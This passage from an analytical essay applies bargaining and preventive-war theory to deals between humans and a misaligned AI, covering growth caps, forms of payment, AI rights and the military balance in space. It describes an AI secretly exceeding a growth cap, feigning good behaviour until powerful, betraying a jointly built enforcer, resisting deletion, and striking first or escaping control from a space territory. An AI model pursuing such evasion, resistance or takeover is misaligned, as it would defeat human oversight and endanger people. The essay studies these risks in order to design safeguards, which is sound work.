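| A tenth | 121 | 25 | 13 |
| A hundredth | 255 | 52 | 27 |
| A millionth | 766 | 158 | 82 |

*Whole years that pass before the AI draws level, if the human side grows 10% a year*

The growth rate matters much more than the size of the grant. At 30% a year, cutting the grant from a tenth to a millionth delays parity by only about 70 years.

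The AI can't keep growing exponentially inside a fixed territory, because it eventually uses all the energy there. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy for the view that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger has limited room to grow and is unlikely to overtake the leader. A border that the AI respects would provide that limit, but only once the AI has filled its territory. Suppose the AI owns one star like the Sun and humans own 99 others. The AI starts out using 10¹³ watts, roughly half of what humanity uses today, and humans start with 99 times as much. If both grow at the rates above, and travel between stars takes no time, the AI uses its star's entire output after about 120 years. Humans are then using less than a millionth as much. They catch up after about 280 years and end with 99 times the AI's energy after about 330. The border therefore leaves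 humans with far more energy in the long run, but they first have to survive about 250 years as the weaker side.

A border also doesn't limit what the AI achieves with each watt. If an AI with 1% of the resources doubled its effectiveness seven times through better software and weapon designs, it would match a human side that hadn't improved.

Goldstein therefore expects the right to self-improvement to be a central dispute between AIs and humans, and sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement shifts some power to the AIs. That seems too pessimistic, because the two sides in Fearon's model manage to bargain over limited, gradual shifts. A sudden jump in an AI's abilities would be harder to bargain over. An off-switch raises the same problem with the roles reversed, because an AI that accepts one loses most of its power at once and has to rely on humans not to use the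 switch.

### Capping the AI's growth

When one side's future strength is the problem, that side can offer to give some of it up. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this option to the usual two-period model, so that each offer covers weapons as well as territory. In that model war never occurs, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the earlier example, the AI could give up enough capability in the first period to keep humans' later chance of winning at 55%. Humans would then get 1.44 from peace, as much as from attacking. The AI would get 0.56 instead of 0.16, so an AI that understood its position would ask for a cap on its own growth.

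States have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 finished and 11 unfinished warships.

Battleships are easy to give up because they have little use outside war. Chadefaux finds that war can return when the same resource provides both wealth and strength, and suggests that China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. Computing power is this kind of resource for an AI. The danger is greatest when the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side, because it then won't make large sacrifices now for peace later. That is a problem for the training described in the previous section, which made models more cautious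 but also more eager for immediate rewards.

Goldstein recommends caps on how fast AI capabilities grow and a ban on AIs improving AIs. A cap on growth would have to be very precise to work over long periods. If the AI in the table is allowed to grow at 10% a year but secretly grows at 12%, it goes from a hundredth of all resources to parity in 255 years.

Secrecy also affects whether humans attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that the threat of preventive war deters a state from arming if everyone would see it doing so. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a nuclear programme can take many years to produce weapons, which gives stronger states time to strike first. A state that can arm secretly may be tempted to finish its arsenal before its rivals notice, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive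 evidence that it is arming.

By this reasoning, a cap on factories, energy use and spacecraft has a fair chance of working even if humans can't read the AI's mind, because those things are large and take time to build. A cap on intelligence is much weaker. The AI might need no new construction to make a better version of itself, and an AI that was obeying the cap could not easily prove it. (How much humans could learn by inspecting AI minds is a matter for the section on borders.)

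Mild containment might help humans judge an AI they cannot inspect. An AI that expects complete freedom in return for good behaviour has a strong incentive to behave well until it is powerful. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that the rising side has less reason to send dishonest signals if the declining side practises limited containment short of war. Good behaviour under partial restrictions would then be better evidence of an AI's intentions than good behaviour under a promise to lift all restrictions, though it would still be weak evidence if the AI were willing to wait a thousand years.

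### Compensating the side that loses ground

The AI could instead compensate humans now for what they will lose later. But in the two-period example, even if the AI hands over everything in the first period, humans are still 0.36 short of what they could expect from attacking. The AI would have to hand over the rest in the second period, when it could refuse.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* considers whether a bond market can help, and finds that the most dangerous shifts in power are less likely but more extreme. An unlikely but enormous leap in an AI's abilities would be one example. Borrowing would be difficult anyway, because if humans and the AI own everything between them, there is no outsider to lend.

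Territory may be better compensation than money because it also restores the balance of power. When Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, Russia looked for ways to make up for Austria's loss of relative power, and they settled on both taking land from Poland. In space, the two sides could divide unclaimed stars instead, without taking territory from anyone. Whenever the AI settled a new star system, humans would be entitled to settle enough new systems to keep the balance. But this compensates humans only for expansion they can see. If the AI becomes ten times more capable without expanding its territory, humans may not know they are owed compensation, and the AI would have no reason to tell them.

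Humans should also be wary of compensation that the AI could take back once it is stronger. The most useful compensation would be things that make humans harder to defeat, such as better shields, more widely scattered settlements, or weapons sure to survive a first strike. Humans could confirm that they had received these without inspecting the AI, but they would still need some idea of what it could do to judge whether the protection was enough.

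### AIs that bind themselves

Everything above assumes that a strong party can't bind itself to a promise. *Freeing Thucydides* questions this assumption for AIs. It suggests that rivals could give up their weapons to an AI designed to follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee to do. They might train this enforcer together, inspect each other's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), or keep the weights in joint custody. Small agreements could come first and grow into comprehensive ones.

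If this worked, it would solve the problem in the two-period example. The enforcer would impose the 80/20 split in the second period, when the AI would otherwise demand more, so humans would have no reason to attack in the first. The AI would also gain, since its share would no longer depend on human goodwill.

Even very intelligent negotiators might not agree on what the enforcer should enforce. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that many deals are usually better than war, each favouring one side or the other. Two AIs could have different standards of fairness and each be committed to rejecting any deal that falls below its own, perhaps to avoid exploitation. They would face the same problem in choosing a common standard, because every standard also favours someone.

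Trust is the larger problem if one party is a misaligned AI. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting weights does not by itself reveal how a model will behave, and that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. It argues that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. That is reasonable for two sides with equally capable AIs, since each can catch the other's tricks. But if the humans' own systems were weaker than the misaligned AI, they would be handing their weapons to a machine that the AI understood better than they did. If their systems were just as capable, they would have to trust those systems, having already misjudged one AI. Starting with small agreements would reveal careless cheating and honest mistakes, but an AI that planned to betray the arrangement only once the enforcer held every weapon would keep all the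 earlier agreements.

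## Which forms of payment give the AI the least power

Even if nobody can make the AI keep its promises, humans can choose what they pay it with, and they should judge each form of payment by what the AI could do with it if it turned hostile. A trillion dollars' worth of computing power, for example, would be far more useful in a war than a trillion dollars' worth of music.

| Form of payment | Who controls it | When it could become force | What the AI has to rely on |
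|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent under supervision | Humans, who approve each purchase | When supervisors misjudge a purchase | Fair supervisors |
| Funds in escrow | Trustees | On release | Humans still being willing to pay years later |
| Goods that humans produce for it | Humans, who keep the factories | Only if the goods have a second use | Humans continuing to produce them |
| Ownership without control | Human managers | When the AI gains influence over the managers | Managers and courts |
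| Territory that it governs | The AI | As soon as it can build there | Its own defences and human restraint |

*Five ways to pay a misaligned AI*

The safer a payment is for humans, the more the AI depends on them to deliver it, which makes it harder to get the AI to accept. Suppose an AI that values resources linearly has a 5% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything, so attacking is worth 4% of all resources to it. If humans offer it a tenth of all resources as territory, and it sees a 90% chance of getting and keeping them, the offer is worth 9% and the AI accepts. If humans offer the same tenth in escrow, and it sees only a 30% chance of ever receiving it, the offer is worth 3% and the AI refuses. Humans would have to promise more than 13% of all resources in escrow for the AI to prefer the offer to war.

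Once the AI has its tenth, safe payments give it less reason to attack. If its chance of winning equals its share of the resources that either side can use for war, an AI that governs its tenth has a 10% chance, and attacking is worth 8%. It prefers peace only if it is at least 80% sure that humans will leave its holdings alone. If it could turn only a tenth of those holdings into weapons, its chance of winning would be about 1.1%, and it would need to be only 9% sure.

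### Supervised money and escrow

A rule against any spending that raises the risk of a takeover would be stricter than Redwood Research's rule against harmful spending. Many purchases that hurt nobody would fail this test. A billion dollars would pay 10,000 people $100,000 each for a year, and they could become loyal to their employer without doing anything illegal. An AI could also ask humans to run scientific simulations, supposedly for their own sake, that it needed to design a weapon. Supervisors less capable than the AI might never notice. A short list of permitted purchases would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, but the AI would value the money less.

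Very small payments are the easiest to supervise. Forethought adds that an AI could believe a promise of 10 cents a day, because humans can easily afford it. If an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a year's pay would rent one for about 15 hours. But a million copies that pooled their pay could rent about 1,700 chips all year, so any limit should apply to the combined pay of all copies.

With escrow, nobody has to judge purchases until later. Redwood Research would release some of the money early, when humans can partly confirm that the AI is cooperating, and would pay immediately for improvements the AI can demonstrate right away, to build a record of kept promises. The rest of the money depends on the later investigation, so the foundation holding it might have to keep the AI's weights and records of its actions, perhaps for decades.

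As Redwood Research acknowledges, deferred payment doesn't work for an AI that strongly prefers to have its resources now. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year values a fixed payment 50 years away at about half a percent of its face value. A patient AI still has to worry that humans will cancel the deal. If the chance of this is 1% each year, the deal has a 61% chance of surviving 50 years and a 13% chance of surviving 200.

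Someone also has to decide when humans are secure enough to pay. If humans decide, they can always find a reason to wait another decade, and the AI can predict this. A fixed date would reassure the AI but might release the money at a dangerous moment.

Holding the payment in escrow can also make it larger. A fund that starts with a thousandth of all wealth and earns 5% a year, in an economy that grows by 3% a year, would own nearly 5% of all wealth after 200 years. Escrow gives humans time to prepare before the AI can spend the money, but they still have to decide which purchases are safe.

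### Goods and ownership

An AI may care about a result without needing to produce it itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of an AI that only wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Humans could pay this AI by running the search themselves and keeping the computers. The AI would get what it wants but almost nothing it could use to fight. It could also check that humans were paying, because it is easy to confirm that a number is prime. But an AI that wanted happy digital minds in a distant galaxy would have to trust human reports about them.

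Paying the AI in finished goods limits how much it can lose if humans break their word. If humans have been paying it by searching for primes, for example, they can stop searching but can't undo the discoveries they have already made. Humans can also cut off a hostile AI's income without fighting. If the goods are physical objects that stay in human territory, the AI would have more to lose by attacking, because an attack would put them at risk. Humans would still have to choose the goods carefully, since the AI could use the steel in a billion tonnes of paperclips for something else.

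Goods won't satisfy every AI. Storing an AI's weights forever would cost very little and give it no power, but an AI that wants to get something done gains little from being stored. An AI that wants to run its own affairs may not care about goods at all.

Ownership without control gives such an AI a little more of what it wants. It could own shares in a company, or even a star system, while human managers ran the property and paid it the income. Its claim would be harder to cancel than a promise of future goods, because humans would have to confiscate its legal property. The danger is that owners usually acquire influence over managers. Giving the AI non-voting shares would reduce that danger, as would barring it from appointing or dismissing managers.

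*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that AIs have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. This property is especially dangerous because an AI with secure control of both could copy or improve itself where humans had no right to interfere. *Against Coercion* raises the obvious objection that the AI might have no reason to stay loyal once it had these rights. Part of its answer is that the arrangement would also protect AIs from each other. That gives an AI with dangerous rivals a good reason to stay loyal, but a million copies with the same goals would need much less protection.

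Property rights might also make it illegal to switch a dangerous AI off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict with each other, and that the law already has ways to resolve this. This could work for an AI in a human data centre, because humans could switch it off first, argue about it in court afterwards, and restore it from a stored copy if they were wrong. But a court order wouldn't help if humans couldn't reach the AI's machines.

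Territory that the AI governs itself is the most dangerous form of payment, because the AI can decide what to build there and humans can't simply stop paying. How soon it becomes a threat depends partly on where it is. An AI state in Antarctica, for example, would be within missile range of every human city.

A mixture of payments might work better than any single form. A small territory could protect some of the AI's copies from a surprise attack without giving it enough resources to conquer anyone. The rest of the grant could come as goods. The AI would then have something humans couldn't easily take away, and humans would still control most of the grant.

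### Giving the AI what it wants cheaply

Humans could meet the AI's wants that are easiest to satisfy without negotiating a large grant. For example, training might leave an AI wanting high scores for its work. If it cares only about the score, and not about whether the score changes the model that people use, its developer could easily guarantee high scores for as long as nobody caught the AI undermining human control. The AI would then have less reason to cheat, and the scores wouldn't help it fight a war.

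There is a political argument against this. Feeding people usually makes a government more stable, but people who fundamentally oppose the regime may use the time and energy they no longer spend finding food to organise a rebellion.

An AI could behave in a similar way if nine tenths of its motivation was to get high scores and the rest was to gain power. It would mostly pursue scores until it had enough of them, and then pursue almost nothing but power. It would still be more careful than an AI that cared only about power, because it could lose its scores if humans caught it. Humans would therefore want good evidence that an AI had no ambitious preferences before satisfying its modest ones, and that evidence is much harder to get than a list of the modest ones. An AI far more powerful than humanity also might not need humans to provide its scores.

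A reader commenting on Redwood Research's proposal suggests making payments depend on what the AI values, for example by paying much more to AIs that value resources linearly. These AIs need more to stay peaceful, but this would give the most resources to the AIs with the most reason to fight for the rest. Large payments to them should therefore come in forms that are hard to turn into weapons.

### Whether paying nothing would be safer

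Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AI nothing, to avoid whatever risk payment carries, would probably lead to war with any misaligned AI strong enough to have some chance of winning. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has a strong incentive to delete or retrain it if their goals conflict. The authorities would help the developer if the AI resisted.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and the AI each get 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking makes no difference, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

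A right not to be deleted might not be enough. In one version of the model, such a right guarantees the AI 1,500 if it obeys humans who exploit it, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting them, and humans keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the right no longer works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, and if they did leave it alone, it would attack.

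Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades the total exceeds the 5,000 that either could get from a surprise attack. They also cite evidence from human societies, including less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. Unlike either of those groups, however, an AI might be able to replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

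The model ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But discounting can also limit the total value of all future trades. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, trading forever is worth only 300. For the total to exceed 5,000, the AI has to value each trade at more than 99.94% of the one before. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would meet this threshold if it traded daily, but not if it made the same trade weekly.

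Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side will trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If trade is worth 6,000 to each, either will attack unless it sees at least a 50% chance that the other will cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough.

Trade may also stop restraining an AI that no longer needs human partners. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to offer, but they think comparative advantage could delay that for a very long time. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she still saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. But if it was short of energy, which humans also need, Salib and Goldstein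 say it would have a strong incentive to take all the energy and let humans starve.

Both sides can gain from trade through comparative advantage, but the AI might gain even more by taking what humans live on. Feeding one person takes about a fifth of a hectare of farmland. Solar panels on that land might produce 30 kilowatts on average, enough for about twenty of today's most powerful AI chips. For trade alone to keep the peace, a person's work would have to be worth more to the AI than those chips, unless the AI would lose a lot by seizing the land.

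A large grant of territory could remove one reason for an AI to keep humans alive, which is that they supply its chips and electricity. With its own star system, it could produce both. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt them. That threat would do little to deter an AI with its own chip factories. If humans pay in goods instead, the AI continues to depend on them for as long as they can keep control of the factories.

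Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would make AIs more dangerous only if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to become so powerful that it no longer feared a war or gained from trade. They expect rights to do more good than harm, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway.

But that comparison is with an AI that has nothing to lose. Redwood Research's foundation would also give the AI something to lose, without giving it computers or factories of its own. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a good argument for paying the AI, but a much weaker one for letting it control what it receives. Salib and Goldstein could reply that an AI has no reason to trust a payment it has no legal right to keep. A foundation with a legal duty to the AI would only partly solve this, since its trustees would still be human.

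Salib and Goldstein would combine AIs' rights with duties to stop AIs from using their property to gain power. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI escape human control, because the violation might do no immediate harm. This could work for an AI with a bank account on Earth, but collecting a fine from an AI that governed its own star system would require someone to travel there.

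## Attack and defence in the solar system and between nearby stars

If humans handed over territory soon after making a deal, nearly all of them would still be living on Earth. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes this as the period when humanity is most vulnerable, because everyone is on one planet whose orbit is predictable billions of years ahead. An attacker would already know where to aim, and humans couldn't move Earth out of the way. The AI could spread its copies over hundreds of asteroids and moving stations, so any single hit would threaten it much less.

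### How distance changes an attack

A laser beam gives no warning at any distance, because nothing can arrive ahead of it. But it is hard to aim, because the target has twice the light lag in which to move. A relativistic projectile, an object sent at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy what it hits, can correct its course on the way, but defenders who see the launch have a little time to react. At 90% of the speed of light, they have a ninth of the light lag.

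| Distance between the two sides | Light lag, one way | Warning of a projectile, if defenders see the launch | How far a target can stray before a beam arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 26 metres |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 20 seconds to 2.4 minutes | 4 to 26 km |
| Earth to the Kuiper Belt | 5.5 hours | 37 minutes | 400 km |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | Almost 6 months | 2.7 million km |
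| 100 light-years | 100 years | 11 years | 63 million km |

*Projectiles travel at 90% of the speed of light; the target changes its speed by 10 metres a second without warning*

Inside the solar system, an attacker can aim at almost anything it can see. A space station near Mars that dodges at 10 metres a second moves only a few kilometres before the beam arrives, so a slightly wider beam would still hit it.

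A lack of energy would not delay an attacker for long either. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, carries roughly 3 × 10²³ joules of kinetic energy at 20 kilometres a second. A 2,700-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries as much. Solar collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's output would gather that much energy in under 15 minutes.

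Slow rocks are easier to stop if defenders detect them. A comet nudged out of the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would take about 46 years to fall to Earth. Ignoring Earth's gravity, a sideways push of 2 centimetres a second would make it miss if applied ten years before impact, but a push applied one day before would have to be more than 70 metres a second. Defenders could also blow the comet apart early, since most of the fragments would miss, but doing so late would cause many impacts instead of one.

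### The argument for striking first

The pseudonymous writer Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence will fail in space. Some early Cold War strategists wanted to strike first because a nuclear attack could come from many places at once, devastate whatever it hit, get past any defence, and arrive before the victim could respond. Gwern thinks war in space meets all four conditions even better. Attackers can come from any direction, a small comet does more damage than an atomic bomb, and news of a moon thrown at nearly the speed of light would reach the victim only shortly before the moon did.

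The nuclear powers tried to deter a first strike by keeping the ability to launch a second, and Gwern accepts that a second strike is possible in space. A fleet could hide far from any star, listen for a regular broadcast from home, and set off to retaliate if the broadcast stopped.

But the fleet would have to know whom to attack. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it, because the mix of isotopes in the fallout differs between producers. A comet from the victim's own Kuiper Belt would carry no such evidence of who sent it. An attacker could even steal a comet from one star system and throw it at another to make the victim blame the wrong party. Gwern concludes that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

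The argument that an attacker could divert a comet without being blamed is overstated if there are only two parties. If a diverted comet hit Earth and a single AI held territory in the outer solar system, humans would have an obvious suspect. The argument is much stronger if several misaligned AIs have grants, because each could hope that humans would blame another. Humans might also mistake a natural comet for an attack.

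Gwern is also less sure that attacks are unstoppable than the conclusion suggests. The essay says a planet's defenders can dig in under hundreds of metres of rock, dump waste heat into the oceans, and build bigger lasers than a ship could carry. But an asteroid could carry lasers too, and these would only have to hold off the defenders until impact. Gwern says it isn't clear who would win this exchange, but then assumes the attacker would.

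Such an attack might also be hard to hide. Changing the speed of Halley's Comet by one kilometre a second would take at least 10²⁰ joules. Spread over a year, that is about 3 trillion watts, a sixth of all the power humanity uses today, and the engines would give off a lot of heat. But an AI that owned asteroids would have innocent reasons to move them, such as mining, so humans might see the engines without knowing what they were for.

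More worryingly, a surprise attack could hit every known settlement at once even without hidden comets, because each side can use peacetime to map everything the other has built. Planets would be the easiest targets. Conquering settlements would be much harder than destroying them, because an invading fleet has to slow down in full view of the defenders. So a war in the solar system might tend towards extermination even if it began over something small.

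I find this convincing about Earth but not about humanity as a whole.

 

If humans had settlements scattered through the solar system, some in places the AI had never mapped, they could survive the loss of Earth and strike back. Until such settlements exist, humans would have to keep their retaliatory weapons on or near Earth, where an attacker would aim first.

### What satellites can tell us

Nobody has fought a war between settlements in space, so the nearest evidence is a debate about satellites. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020) disputes the common claim by American officials that attackers have the advantage in orbit, but accepts that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend. A satellite follows a predictable path, armour adds weight that could have gone to equipment, and the weapon that destroys a satellite is cheaper than the satellite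 itself.

But armies want satellites for the information they gather and transmit, which a country can get in many ways. The number of active satellites grew from around 500 in 2008 to more than 2,200 by the end of 2019. If an attacker destroys one, the signal can move to another within moments. Townsend therefore judges that the attacker has a strong advantage against a single satellite, neither side has much advantage in a fight over a constellation, and the defender has a slight advantage in a fight over a country's entire access to space.

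Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues by contrast that space favours attackers. On land, defenders benefit from hiding places, fortifications and nearby supplies, while attackers tire as they advance. Space is remote and has few places to hide, which removes most of these benefits, so Kleitz considers an immediate counterattack the best defence. Even so, Kleitz doesn't think war is inevitable, because deterrence and arms control can reduce the temptation to strike first.

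The two disagree less than they seem to, since a country could lose most exchanges in orbit and still keep its access to space. Neither case applies directly to settlements. Satellites depend on factories and launch sites on Earth, whereas a settlement can have its own industry, dig into rock and repair itself. The loss is also worse, because destroying a settlement kills the people in it, while destroying a satellite removes only part of a service.

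The comparison is most useful for showing that humans would be more vulnerable than the AI. Humans depend on Earth, which is like the single satellite that nobody can protect. An AI with a thousand copies could lose some of them and keep working, as the constellation can.

Townsend also warns about weapons in orbit that could hit the ground. They would leave the defender very little time to react and would be easy to destroy, so in a crisis each side would feel pressure to use them before losing them. An AI with territory in Earth orbit would put both sides in much the same position.

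### Whether an AI in space could outgrow Earth

The AI might not need to attack early. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could come to dominate the others without military action. An AI with a few asteroids and permission to build solar collectors could try the same.

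Suppose the AI starts with one gigawatt of solar power, about the output of a large power station, and doubles it every year. Humans start with the 20 trillion watts they use today and also double it every year, but they stay on Earth. After 13 years they are using as much power as all the sunlight that falls on the planet, and we assume their growth stops there. (Waste heat would probably stop it sooner.) At that point the AI has less than half the power humanity uses today. It catches up with humanity after 27 years, and after 40 it has more than 6,000 times as much power as Earth. After about 58 years it would be using the Sun's whole output.

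The same numbers support the objection that, by growing on Earth, one party could become far stronger than all the others before anybody's space industry matters. Whoever can build self-replicating factories in space can probably build them on Earth too, and Earth has room for 13 doublings before sunlight becomes the limit. In the example, humans have an enormous lead for the first two decades and could easily wreck the AI's collectors, which would be thin, fragile and close by. If humans expanded into space at the same rate, they would stay 20,000 times ahead until they began to run out of sunlight.

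A small grant in the solar system is most dangerous if humans stay at home. To be safe, they would have to control enough of the solar system to defeat anything that could be built from the rest, and grow their industry as fast as the AI does. If the AI's industry doubled every six months while theirs doubled every year, the AI would catch up in under 14 years.

A podcast from Forethought discusses whether a lead in space could make up for falling behind on Earth. It mentions other advantages of starting early, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. A party that fills the orbits nearest the Sun can also shade everyone else's solar collectors. Humans who foresaw this would have the usual motive for preventive war, and the means to wage it for the first two decades.

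### Between neighbouring stars

Defenders have more time to respond if the attack comes from the nearest star. Suppose the AI launches a projectile at Earth from there at 90% of the speed of light, and humans see the launch. If they immediately fire a laser at the projectile, the beam reaches it almost three months before impact. A sideways push of less than one metre a second is then enough to make it miss. If they first spot the projectile one light-hour away, roughly Saturn's closest distance to Earth, the push has to be about 30 kilometres a second.

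The projectile can steer back on course if it has fuel left, so defenders would also want to burn out its engines and sensors. Their success therefore depends heavily on how early they see it coming.

Laser beams are dangerous even between neighbouring stars, although they take years to arrive. An array of mirrors about 8 kilometres across could focus a laser on an area the size of Earth from the nearest star. If the laser used a thousandth of the Sun's output, it would deliver enough energy to boil away the oceans in about three hours. Earth could not avoid the beam, because an attacker could predict where Earth would be four years later.

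A moving habitat has a better chance, but it has to change its speed by a lot. If it changes its speed by 10 metres a second, the attacker has to cover a circle 2.7 million kilometres in radius. An AI that could turn its star's entire output into a beam could cover that circle with light 12,000 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. The habitat would have to change its speed by about one kilometre a second to dilute the beam to roughly the strength of sunlight. If the attacker were 100 light-years away, a change of 50 metres a second would be enough.

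Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge in which prepared defenders have a strong advantage in wars between galaxies, and the advantage grows with distance. Between neighbouring stars the two sides look closely matched, with perhaps a slight advantage for a defender who has spread out, keeps moving and watches the sky. The attacker still has to act on old information, and its invasion fleet still has to brake as it approaches the defender's established industry. A defender who keeps people and factories on planets loses most of this advantage.

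### The race to launch

Whoever controls a large part of the Sun's output can also start claiming the rest of the universe. Forethought estimates that this would take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is consistent with that estimate and describes a replicating probe with a payload of only 30 grams.

Most of the probe's weight is fuel for slowing down. To stop from a speed *v*, a rocket has to start out e^(artanh(*v*/*c*)/*u*) times as heavy as it ends up, where *c* is the speed of light and *u* is the exhaust speed as a fraction of *c*. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at 0.0397 for nuclear fission. A fission rocket stopping from half the speed of light would therefore have to start out about a million times as heavy as its payload, or 31 tonnes for 30 grams. A 15-tonne fusion rocket could stop from 80% of the speed of light, and probes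 travelling at that speed could reach about 762 million galaxies. Sending one to each would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in half an hour. Spare probes and losses at launch would add to this.

*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) assumes much heavier probes, each with a payload of about a tonne plus 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment. It also assumes 100 to 1,000 probes for each galaxy, because most would fail on the way. The whole programme would use about 0.1% of the Sun's output for a few thousand years. This equals a few years of the Sun's full output, which is thousands of times more than six hours.

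The difference matters for a grant of resources to an AI. On the lower estimate, an AI that gained control of the Sun's output for a single day could send probes to every galaxy within reach. On the higher estimate, humans would have years to notice and respond. They could also look for the launcher, since a magnetic launcher gentle enough for the heavier probes might be hundreds of times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

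Forethought points out that if settled star systems are much easier to hold than to take, whoever reaches each system first could keep it, which would fix the division of the universe for good. Over long distances, arriving first depends more on speed than on launch date. A probe at 99% of the speed of light that leaves ten years after one at 90% overtakes it within about 100 light-years. On a journey of a million light-years, the faster probe could leave 100,000 years later and still arrive first. A head start of a few years therefore decides who gets the nearby stars, but it decides who gets distant galaxies only if both sides' probes are almost equally fast, or if the leader uses its head start to stop the other side from launching.

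Apart from the rivalry, neither side has much reason to hurry to launch probes to other galaxies. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that, of at least a billion reachable galaxies, the expansion of the universe puts about one more out of reach each year. If both sides agreed not to launch anything for a thousand years, they would lose around a millionth of what they had to divide. But a single probe that got out despite the agreement could start settling a whole cluster of galaxies.

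### Where and when to make a grant

While most people live on Earth, an AI should not govern territory anywhere in the solar system, because no location is safe in every respect. Near Mercury, sunlight is almost seven times as strong as at Earth, so the AI could grow quickly. In the Kuiper Belt, sunlight is about 1,600 times weaker than at Earth, but the AI might run on fusion instead, and it would have plenty of comets to throw and plenty of room to hide. An AI on the Moon would be easy to watch and hit, but it could also easily watch and hit Earth.

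Until then, humans could compensate the AI with goods or through escrow. They could consider giving it territory once enough people and weapons are away from Earth to survive a surprise attack, once human industry in space is well ahead of anything the AI could build, and once telescopes cover the outer solar system. The size of the human lead matters more than the date, because an AI that can double its industry in months could erase a lead that looked safe when the two sides signed the deal.

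Humans would be safer with the AI at a star 100 light-years away than on an asteroid or at the nearest star, because they would have up to 11 years' warning of a projectile instead of minutes or months. If they owned the launcher, they could also send the AI at half the speed of light, so that it arrived after 200 years, and send their own probes at 90%, which would arrive after 111. Humans would then have 89 years to settle the neighbouring stars and build defences before the AI could start building its first factory. An AI that wanted its share soon would refuse, but a patient one might accept, especially if it could spend the journey switched off.

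## Attack and defence between settled galaxies

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 25,000 times as far away as a star at 100 light-years. If an AI received a galaxy there, both sides would have millions of years to grow before either could hurt the other. Any war would therefore probably be between two galaxy-wide civilisations, each able to use most of its galaxy's energy and matter.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the essay behind Wiblin's account of war in space, Beren Millidge considers a war between a civilisation that holds the Milky Way and one that holds Andromeda. They are about equally strong, have no technology left to invent, and can't exceed the speed of light. Millidge concludes that a watchful defender could hold out while using far fewer resources than the attacker, in a war that might last millions or even billions of years. Some of the essay's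 numbers are wrong, one by a factor of about 20,000. The conclusion mostly holds after they are corrected, but it depends heavily on both sides being alert and about equally strong.

### Lasers

A laser beam spreads as it travels, and it spreads less if it comes from a wider array of lasers. At a distance *L*, light of wavelength *λ* from an array of width *D* covers a circle of radius *r* = 1.22*λL*/*D*. Millidge imagines arrays thousands of kilometres across that can hit targets a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. But lighting a circle 300 kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance, using infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, would take an array about 10¹¹ metres wide, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would light a circle nearly 6 million kilometres in radius.

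A galaxy-wide civilisation could probably build the larger array. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025), which concerns the search for alien lasers, ranks civilisations by the size of their laser arrays. It associates an array 10¹¹ metres on a side with a civilisation that uses roughly the output of a single star. At one kilogram per square metre, the array would weigh about a seventh as much as the Moon. The builders would need an array that large to keep it from melting. Sending a star's entire output through an array 5,000 kilometres wide would require every square metre to emit about 20 trillion watts, compared with about 40,000 watts for the larger array.

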